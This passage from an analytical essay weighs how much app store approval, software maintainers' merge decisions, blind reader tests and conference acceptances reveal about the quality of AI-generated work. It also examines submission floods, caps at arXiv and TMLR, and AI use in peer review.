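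*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a January 2026 paper, found the same reversal. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. The two papers hardly count as independent confirmation, because they have the same lead author, similar designs, and the same 28 experts and 131 general readers.

The New York Times ran a much larger test in March 2026, a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Sampling error is negligible with that many readers, but the quiz used only five pairs of passages, and a different five could have reversed such a narrow result. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that an AI model chose the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence and that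 longer ones would probably favour human writers.

Blind tests also don't show whether readers would still like the writing if they knew AI wrote it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with about 250 people, readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 when they were labelled as human-written, 4.52 when labelled as AI-written and 4.37 when unlabelled. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but with groups of about 85, the experiment could have missed a penalty of around half a point for the AI label. Readers who pay for a novel and learn afterwards that AI wrote it may also react more strongly than volunteers who see the label before they start.

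## What does approval by an app store or a software project say about AI code?

App stores and software projects can run code to see whether it works, which an editor cannot do with a novel. App stores check that the code works and follows their rules. Software maintainers check for more because they have to maintain the code afterwards, so their approval is better evidence that the code is good.

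### What Apple's reviewers see

Developers who want an iPhone or Mac app in Apple's App Store send Apple the finished program. A reviewer tries it and checks it against Apple's guidelines. An app should fail if it crashes, has obvious gaps, mishandles personal data or breaks Apple's payment rules. According to AppleInsider, a person still looks at every submission, although AI tools now help.

An app store reviewer doesn't receive the source code, and so can't tell whether it is well organised or whether anyone could repair it in a year. The reviewer also doesn't see much of what the program does in unusual circumstances. Apple's guidelines let reviewers reject apps that are nearly useless or that copy others, but this seems to stop only the crudest cases. TechSpot (2026) describes both complaints about AI-generated clones of established apps and media reports of new apps that don't work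 as advertised.

An excellent app and a dull one that runs properly are therefore about equally likely to be approved. Approval is decent evidence that a program runs and follows the rules, but it shows almost nothing else.

Apple's rejections can be just as uninformative. One guideline bars apps from downloading or running code that changes their features, because users should get the program that Apple reviewed. In March 2026, Apple blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode, two apps for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in plain language and a model writes it. At the end of the month it removed a third, Anything, whose co-founder had offered to show the generated programs in a web browser instead, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* (2026). Apple objected to apps changing after review, and would have done so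 even if the generated code had been flawless.

### Many more apps, hardly more downloads

Developers added 235,800 new apps to the store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to AppleInsider's report of figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. The total for the year reached almost 560,000 by the end of June, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. Downloads grew much more slowly, by 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026, according to TechSpot.

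AppleInsider refers to the new apps as submissions, but The Information, which first reported the figures, described the 2025 total as apps that "showed up in the App Store" (quoted in the blog post *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing*, 2026). If The Information is right, the figures count approved apps and leave out those Apple rejected, so they don't give an acceptance rate.

The link to AI is inferred from timing. Abraham Yousef, an analyst at Sensor Tower, notes that the rise coincides with the arrival of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, but the data don't show how developers wrote their apps. The link is probably real, since the number of new apps fell by 46% between 2016 and 2024 before rising. But the full-year record of 890,000 was set in 2016, before these tools existed, so large numbers of approvals are possible without AI.

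Total downloads cover every app in the store, and they depend on how many people own iPhones and how much time they have. An excellent new app may take most of its downloads from older ones and leave the total unchanged, so the flat downloads don't show that the new apps are bad.

A better test is to track how much people use the new apps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this for the App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, measuring use by ratings or downloads in the first three months after launch. The number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total early use did not increase on any of the four. If 84% more apps share the same amount of use, the average app gets 46% less.

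The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience also rose. This is evidence against the possibility that people are replacing popular apps with niche ones that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues see two remaining explanations, that the additional apps are poor or that people need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Some people may also be making apps only for themselves and a few friends.

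TechSpot attributes most of the surge to people with little or no coding experience. If so, AI tools are doing nearly all the programming for tens of thousands of apps that run well enough for Apple to list them, which no tool could do for such people in 2022. Approval is reasonable evidence of this substantial ability, though it can't show that the apps are any good.

### How long the queue is

Developers say the surge has slowed Apple's app reviews. Spencer Dailey wrote in March that reviews of his Mac app typically took five days, three to five times as long as before. In August Marco Arment, another developer, said most reviews took six days or more. The Next Web mentions waits of seven to more than 30 days. Apple denies that reviews are taking longer and says it handles 90% of submissions within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days. *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* points out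 that Apple's earlier figure was 90% within 24 hours.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Apple processes more than 200,000 submissions a week, so the 10% that take longer than 48 hours amount to about 20,000. If the other 90% took one day on average, the slow ones would have to average six days to produce Apple's overall figure, and six days is close to what the developers describe. Many of the complaints concern Mac apps, which are a small part of the total.

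It is less clear that AI caused the delays. The first quarter had roughly 108,000 more new apps than the same quarter of 2025, or about 8,000 more a week. That is only 4% of the submissions Apple processes, most of which are evidently updates and repeat attempts. AI may have increased those too, and a new app probably takes longer to review than an update. But Arment wrote that the summer's delays had begun suddenly about a month earlier, rather than building up over the year as AI coding spread, which suggests a problem inside Apple.

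### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers read the code itself. In the METR comparison described earlier, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. METR recorded that some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. The acceptance rate hardly reflected the first improvement because a change that is almost good enough still counts as a rejection, just as a hopeless one does.

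METR also found signs that the maintainers' approval rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but it treats this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In some ways METR's review was easier to pass than a real one. The tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests. They were also making hypothetical decisions about old versions of their projects, so they would not have to maintain the code they approved.

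Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in late October, is the newest attempt to apply a maintainer's standard. As in the first version, tests and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A change that fails any of these scores zero. Any other change receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

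One task in the first version was to create a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Cognition acknowledges that this behaves identically to using the function for every line, so neither an app reviewer nor a user would have noticed the difference. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the change scored zero.

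FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The share of its changes that pass every blocking criterion must be at least as high as its 49.1% score, and is probably somewhat higher, because a change that passes can still lose points for style. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes.

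The standard may also be stricter than the one the projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, partly because Cognition repeatedly found flaws in the originals. One had a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Human contributors would presumably lose points under this standard too, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

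The higher standard also widened the gaps between models. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and is about 28 points behind on the new one. An approval process like Apple's, where reviewers check only the finished program, can't reveal differences of this kind.

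Cognition sells a coding agent, and a language model is an imperfect judge of style. But the benchmark counts every attempt, including failures, and the best model's score of 49.1% means it meets a demanding standard about half the time or more. This gives evidence about reliability that a single merged change can't provide.

### Changes that companies keep

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, providing a large set of real merge decisions. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

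AI does not account for all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, but even this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

There is little sign that people met the public target without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. But output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance.

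The company merged 91% of pull requests at the start of the period and 85% at the end. It merged AI-authored changes as often as other changes by the same developer in the same month, even though the AI-authored ones were larger. This looks much better than METR's result, but the two are hard to compare because the company's developers had newer models and could check a change before submitting it and correct it after a colleague objected.

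The review process had also changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has changed this much, even before considering how a doubled workload affects reviewers' judgement.

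What happened after merging is more informative than approval, because bad code causes trouble no matter who approved it. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude because they miss faults that take months to appear, and because a growing number of pull requests lowers the share that are reversals. Still, a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely given these results.

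The study therefore supports the fairly strong claim that developers working with AI tools can produce perhaps 50% more changes, and that the company keeps them. It isn't evidence that the tools could work without the developers, who decided what to build and were responsible for the result. Conditions at the firm were also unusually favourable, with many new repositories and no limit on spending for the tools.

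### From code to releases

A merged change still has to reach users. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of AI's effect remains by that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

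| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The results can look impressive or disappointing depending on whether someone quotes the first row or the last. Lines of code are a poor measure of achievement because a good programmer often solves a problem with fewer of them. Releases are closer to what users care about, but they depend on much besides programming.

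Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how well one can replace the other, at 0.25. At that value, extra code is a poor replacement for the time people spend reviewing and deciding.

In the model, if human effort stays fixed, the output of the next stage can grow by at most a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), however much the supply of code grows. Here θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when its supply rises by 1%. Taking θ as 0.5 for illustration, the limit is a factor of 1.26. Multiplying the supply by 2.8 already raises output by a factor of 1.24, so writing code better or faster beyond that point adds almost nothing.

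If this is the right explanation, a 30% rise in releases is weak evidence about the quality of AI code, because even perfect code would have to wait for people at later stages of the release process. A similar pattern could arise if much of the additional code were worthless, and by its own account the study can measure quality only indirectly. The study is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI can do everything a software developer does. A system that could would not leave such a large gap between writing code and releasing it, at least not where people let it do the whole job. Developers were not yet using AI this way during the study, which covers tools up to early 2026 and mostly public projects.

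### curl's bug bounty

Unlike companies, volunteer projects usually can't pay for more review, and some have restricted what people may send them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 because worthless reports, many of them AI-generated, were using up the security team's time. By his account, more than 15% of reports once described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025.

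The share of reports that curl confirmed depended heavily on who was sending them, so its decline doesn't measure how well AI finds flaws. In autumn 2025 curl's maintainers fixed about 50 bugs from a list that Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, had compiled with AI tools. Rogers knew what he was looking for, whereas the prospect of a reward had encouraged anyone with a chatbot to send in reports.

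## How does the number of attempts change what one acceptance means?

One acceptance of an AI-generated paper is weaker evidence of capability if it came after many attempts. A large number of submissions from other people can also change how good a paper has to be to get accepted. When curl paid for security reports, the share that described real flaws fell as more people sent in speculative reports, and people can submit AI-generated papers speculatively too.

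### One paper, one decision

The strength of an acceptance as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of acceptance if the work meets the standard divided by the probability if it does not. With the error rates that Lu and colleagues took from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that meets the standard is accepted 48% of the time and one that falls short is accepted 17% of the time. The ratio is 0.48 / 0.17, or about 2.8, so one acceptance nearly triples the odds that the paper meets the standard.

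A reader's conclusion depends on the odds they started with. Someone who gave the paper a 10% chance of being good enough, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 2.8 to 9, or about 24%, and still think the paper probably falls short. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 2.8 to 1, or about 74%.

Rejections are also evidence. At these error rates, committees reject 52% of papers that meet the standard and 83% of those that don't, a ratio of about 0.63. Two rejections roughly cancel one acceptance, since 2.8 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 1.1. If two conferences turned a paper down before a third accepted it, the reader who started at 10% should end up at 11%, but will end up at 24% if the announcement mentions only the third conference.

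These error rates measure disagreement between committees, so strictly speaking, an acceptance nearly triples the odds that a second committee would also accept the paper. If committees make their mistakes independently, an acceptance raises the odds that the paper meets the standard by at least the same factor, because the second committee's mistakes make the first committee's decision look less informative than it is.

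However, the acceptance is hardly evidence that the results are real. The ratio for that claim is close to 1, because invented results can fool any committee that sees only the manuscript.

### Many papers, one acceptance

Suppose a system writes only substandard papers, and each has a 17% chance of being accepted. Reviewers reject all N papers with probability 0.83^N, so the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.83^N. That chance is 17% for one paper, 61% for five and 84% for ten. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested cost about $9 a paper, so ten attempts would cost about $90.

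The table compares this system with one whose papers all meet the standard. The last two columns give the factor by which a piece of news should multiply the odds that the developer has the better system.

| Papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance if no paper meets the standard | Chance of at least one acceptance if every paper does | Factor for "at least one got in" | Factor for "exactly one got in" |
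|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 48% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 61% | 96% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 85% | Nearly 100% | 1.2 | 0.04 |

With ten submissions, either system would probably get at least one paper accepted, so knowing only that this happened is almost worthless. The better system would get about five accepted, so exactly one acceptance is strong evidence against the system. A developer with one acceptance in ten has an obvious reason to announce it and leave out the rejections.

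These factors are only illustrations, because real systems write a mixture of good and bad papers. They also apply to the system rather than to the accepted paper. The likelihood ratio for that paper is still 2.8 no matter how many others the developer submitted, but nine rejections of similar papers are a good reason to start from lower odds.

All of these figures assume that the decisions are independent, meaning that for papers of a given quality, one decision doesn't help predict the next. That assumption will often be wrong, because papers by one system tend to have the same faults and papers sent to one workshop may have the same reviewers. For example, if half of all venues are good at spotting the system's usual fault and accept 4% of its papers, while the other half accept 30%, the average is still 17%. But if the developer sends five papers to a single venue, the chance of at least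 one acceptance is 51%, not 61%. For ten papers it is 65%, not 85%. If the papers are nearly identical, they may all be accepted or rejected together, in which case the chance stays at 17% however many the developer sends.

A run of successes at one venue is weaker evidence than it looks. Carl's three accepted short papers all went through one track that aimed to be inclusive. Three acceptances from unrelated venues would have been better evidence.

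Learning between attempts raises the chance of eventual acceptance. If a developer revises a paper after each rejection, and its chance of acceptance rises by five percentage points each time from an initial 17%, the chance that it is accepted within five attempts is 80%. The revisions may have improved the research, in which case the paper may deserve acceptance. But a system can also learn what one reviewer likes, as ScientistTwo seems to have done.

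### One acceptance in three

The AI Scientist had one of its three submissions accepted at a workshop that accepted 70% of papers. If each of an average submitter's papers has a 70% chance, that submitter would get at most one of three accepted about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216). The two rejections therefore don't show that the system was below average.

The acceptance doesn't show that the system was above average either, because an average submitter would get at least one of three papers accepted 97% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the system's true acceptance rate at that workshop runs from about 1% to 91%.

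A modestly larger trial could have been more informative. Four acceptances out of twelve is the same proportion as one out of three, but an average submitter would get four or fewer out of twelve less than 1% of the time. The team had a good reason to stop at three, since volunteers had to read the papers, but three papers are too few to show whether the system is better or worse than the average submitter.

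Acceptance by a lenient workshop is also weak evidence that a paper meets a stricter standard. Suppose a tenth of the submissions were good enough for the main conference and the workshop accepted all of them. To reach a 70% acceptance rate, it would also have to accept two-thirds of the rest, so an acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper met the main conference's standard by at most 1.5.

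### Who gets credit for the choice

These calculations treat a submission as a random sample of the system's output, but people often choose which output to submit. If a system's drafts meet the standard 10% of the time and its developer submits one at random, the chance of acceptance at the NeurIPS error rates is about 20%. If an expert who can always recognise a good draft chooses from ten of them instead, the chance of acceptance rises to 37% with the same system, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is good.

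Even when an expert judges drafts only as well as a NeurIPS committee, their approval of a draft before submission multiplies the odds that it meets the standard by 2.8. Acceptance then multiplies the odds by 2.8 again, if the expert and the committee make their mistakes independently.

Human researchers also abandon weak drafts, but they choose which ones to submit, so an acceptance reflects their judgement as well as their other abilities. When people choose among an AI system's drafts, the acceptance reflects those people's judgement, not the system's. It still shows that the system can write a good draft, because they could not have chosen one unless the system had written it.

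How much credit should shift from the system to the people choosing among its drafts depends on how many drafts there were and how hard it was to tell them apart. Submitting a randomly chosen AI Scientist draft alongside the experts' choice would have given some idea of how much their choosing helped. If the system makes the choice itself, it should get the credit for that too.

### When other people's papers move the bar

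Other people's submissions affect a paper's chance of acceptance, even if it is the only, unselected paper a system submits. Many conferences accept roughly the same share of papers each year, and Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate what happens when someone floods such a conference with very weak papers. They are worried about deliberate manipulation, but the same arithmetic applies when people submit such papers in good faith.

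If a conference receives Na hopeless papers and Nh others, and accepts a share a of them all, it accepts a(Nh + Na) papers. If it rejects practically all the hopeless ones, the others fill every place, and their effective acceptance rate is a(Nh + Na) / Nh, or a(1 + Na/Nh). Shan and colleagues use Nh for papers by humans, but the formula also works if Nh includes serious AI-generated papers.

A conference that accepts 25% of 10,000 papers accepts 2,500. If it receives another 2,000 hopeless papers and its published acceptance rate stays at 25%, it accepts 3,000. The original 10,000 papers now have a 30% chance. The paper ranked 2,800th would now get in, so an AI system that writes papers of about that quality would start to pass without improving. Even if reviewers rank every paper perfectly, one in six accepted papers would have been rejected before.

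The formula depends heavily on the assumption that none of the added papers are accepted. If the conference accepts a share b of them, the acceptance rate for the other papers becomes a + (a − b)Na/Nh. With b at 17%, the false-acceptance rate from NeurIPS, that rate rises only from 25% to 26.6%. If the added papers are as good as the rest, it stays at 25%.

Heavily AI-written papers seem to be weaker than average, but not hopeless. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) ran an AI detector on submissions to a workshop on how neural networks work internally, which they helped run. Papers that the detector rated as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate than those it rated as human-written. At a venue like that, a flood of heavily AI-written papers would move the acceptance threshold less than the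 simple formula predicts.

The other assumption is that the acceptance rate stays fixed. Shan and colleagues calculated the average rate at 25 conferences from 2021 to 2025, and how much it varied from year to year. These are some of the steadiest and least steady in AI:

| Conference | Average acceptance rate | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ECCV (computer vision) | 24.06% | 0.33 |
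| NeurIPS | 25.53% | 0.53 |
| ACL | 21.15% | 0.60 |
| ICLR | 31.15% | 1.33 |
| ICML | 25.17% | 2.84 |
| AAAI (general AI) | 20.62% | 3.20 |

Five of the 25 had a standard deviation below one point. The most striking is NeurIPS, where Shan and colleagues counted about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and over 30,000 in 2025.

Shan and colleagues take this stability as a sign of an implicit policy. They may be right, but a conference with a fixed standard would also have a steady rate if the new papers were about as good as the old ones. Only a flood of bad papers would distinguish the two, because the acceptance rate would then fall under a fixed standard. So the table shows that some conferences could be vulnerable, but it doesn't show that their standards have already fallen. AAAI's rate has varied so much that the formula is a poor guide to what would happen there.

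### A fixed number of places

If the conference in the example instead has a fixed 2,500 places and rejects all 2,000 hopeless papers, the other papers still have a 25% chance of acceptance. But the published acceptance rate falls to 20.8%, so the conference looks more selective although its standard hasn't changed.

If 17% of the flood of submissions is accepted, those papers take 340 places and the other papers' chance of acceptance falls to 21.6%. This reverses the effect, so a system could start to fail without getting any worse.

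The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had to choose between these policies. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 at the next edition and 801 at ICML 2026, where the workshop had room for roughly 200 posters. Arditi and colleagues write that they did not want to reject papers that met the standard just because space had run out, so they accepted the extra ones as virtual posters. That was fair to the authors, but an acceptance can now mean either a place in the room or a virtual poster, and an announcement should specify which.

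ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL and related conferences, has chosen to limit how many papers it reviews. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires every submission from October 2026 to come with a qualified person willing to serve as a reviewer or chair. Submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. About 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record, a group that presumably includes many students as well as people sending spam.

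A paper that loses the lottery is never reviewed, so a developer's record should count it separately from papers that reviewers rejected. The venue's acceptance rate needs the same distinction. If a conference received 17,000 papers, reviewed 12,000 and accepted 2,400, it could report a rate of 20% of reviewed papers or 14% of all submissions, but only the 20% would describe how the reviewers judged the papers.

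### Limits on attempts

Other venues have begun to limit how often people can submit. The largest is arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators first check that the papers are of scholarly interest. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter can send up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time.

Until recently, arXiv moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that AI has made that practical limit uncertain, and describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out a new limit. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to the AI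 category grew more than sixfold over those last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

Total submissions rose again after the cap took effect, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is not enough to show whether the cap has affected the total.

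The total number of submissions may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If he is right, stopping those authors could save a lot of work while barely changing the total. But they may be hard to stop because, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

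Avasthi notes that rejected submissions count towards the cap of two papers a month, so it limits attempts rather than acceptances. The cap is loose, since it still allows 24 submissions a year. If each of 24 substandard papers had a 17% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 99% of the time.

Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time, when AI tools now let some people get from a question to a result in days. The objection has some force, and it also matters for measuring AI. If someone uses an AI system to write ten sound papers in a month, they can get at most two onto arXiv through their own submissions, so the number accepted will understate what the system produced.

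On 17 June 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced much tighter limits on submissions, after single-author papers there had increased 13-fold in one year. Under the new quotas, someone who writes only single-author papers can submit two per calendar year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Active reviewers and editors can submit twice as many. Comments on Arditi and colleagues' analysis link to the announcement and quote from it.

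The comments don't include the original number of single-author papers, so there may still be few of them even after a 13-fold increase. But single-author papers also rose at the interpretability workshop, from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190). Someone with a capable coding agent has less need of co-authors to run the experiments, which probably explains part of the rise at both venues.

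The quota depends on the number of authors because of an idea in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026). Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, argues that counting a paper in full against every co-author's quota is unfair to large teams, since reviewers have only one paper to review. But if the co-authors split the count equally, a person could add eight names to each paper and submit nine times as many.

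Shah's compromise counts a paper with k authors as 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) of a single-author paper against each author's allowance. That fraction is two-thirds for two authors and about 0.35 for nine, so a person who added eight names to every paper could submit less than three times as many. Under TMLR's more generous version of the rule, they could submit 4.5 times as many. Each added author also uses up some of their own allowance, which should make it harder to find people willing to add their names.

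Such a tight limit makes an acceptance more informative, because outsiders know roughly how many attempts the author could have made. If TMLR's reviewers erred as often as NeurIPS's, an author who submitted two substandard papers would have a 31% chance of having at least one accepted, and an author who submitted nine would have an 81% chance. But the quota applies only to TMLR, and the author can send the rejected papers to other venues.

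TMLR is also deliberately raising its standards. According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), from January 2027 it will expect much more ambitious projects than it did a year or two earlier, because AI lets researchers do more with the same effort. A system that gets papers into TMLR in 2026 could therefore have equally good papers rejected in 2027.

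## What happens to the standard when gatekeepers are overloaded?

A flood of submissions can also lower the quality of each review. A reviewer with twice as many papers and no extra time has to spend less time on each. Checking a proof or working out whether a comparison was fair can take hours, so reviewers are likely to cut that work first. They may hand part of the job to a language model, or rely more on what they can see at a glance, such as fluent prose and tidy tables. AI systems produce both easily, so weak AI-generated papers could benefit.

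Reviewers' workload has certainly grown and many of them certainly use AI, but it is much harder to establish whether they make more mistakes as a result.

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng et al., 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The conference's main track had 17,310 reviewers, who wrote about five reviews each. ICLR 2026 assigned its reviewers an average of five papers to review in two weeks. Its senior programme chair, Bharath Hariharan, called this "much higher than what has been done in the past" (Slashdot, *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*).

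### Fluent prose as a guide to quality

Complex writing used to be a rough sign of a good paper, perhaps because authors who were careful with their research were also careful with their writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), and used software to estimate from each abstract whether the authors had used a language model. After authors first appeared to use one, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not.

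The team measured complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence and word length. They then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had been published by a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

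Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by the reviewers' own verdicts, so the reviewers cannot have been fooled very often. Reviewers tended to reject the AI-assisted papers with the most elaborate prose. The study shows that complexity has become a bad guide to what reviewers will accept. A hurried reviewer who still relies on it will probably make mistakes, but the study doesn't show how many reviewers rely on it.

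Another possible explanation for the reversal is that reviewers recognise the style of a language model and mark the paper down for it, even if the research is sound. The software misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and the models available in early 2024 wrote less well than current ones.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may turn to authors' names and institutions instead. The big machine-learning conferences hide names from reviewers, but many journals do not. AI reviewers may not help, since *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites audits in which language models favoured authors from elite institutions when reviewing economics and machine-learning papers. An AI-generated paper from a famous laboratory would then have an advantage over an equally good one from a start-up.

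### Who wrote the review?

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions for AI text. Pangram, which sells an AI detector, screened all 75,800 reviews. It rated 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) credits the story to Miryam Naddaf in *Nature*.

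That is about 16,000 reviews. ICLR papers had roughly four reviews each, so if the AI-generated reviews were assigned to papers at random, about three in five papers had at least one and about one in five had two or more.

False alarms on purely human text are unlikely to explain much of this. When Pangram ran a newer version of its detector on reviews from 2022, the error rate was about 1 in 1,000, which would mean fewer than 100 false alarms among 75,800 reviews. Polished text is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written if AI had polished them. ICLR allowed polishing, so the 21% must include some reviews by people who had read the paper and formed their own opinion.

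ICLR's organisers were cautious for this reason. They ran two detectors and told area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, only about reviews that both detectors rated as entirely AI-generated. They left the area chairs to judge whether those reviews were any good.

Some reviewers clearly delegate to language models carelessly, which can keep out good papers as well as let in bad ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes one reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because a language model had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer insisted that information was missing when it was there, and the authors withdrew the paper. In a third case, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which an AI-text detector rated as fully AI-generated.

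ICML 2026's figure seems to contradict ICLR's. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to. Under a second rule, other reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work.

To catch violations, the organisers put a hidden marker in each manuscript instead of using an ordinary detector. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model and copied out the answer, the marker would usually leave a trace in the review. Reviewers could escape detection if they rewrote the answer or knew about the marker, which was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users, but they put the chance of even one false accusation among all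 the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

Other measures from the same conference give very different results:

| Measure at ICML 2026 | Reviewers who agreed to use no AI | Reviewers allowed limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the hidden marker | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used AI, in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram's detector did not rate as human-written | 52% | 65% |

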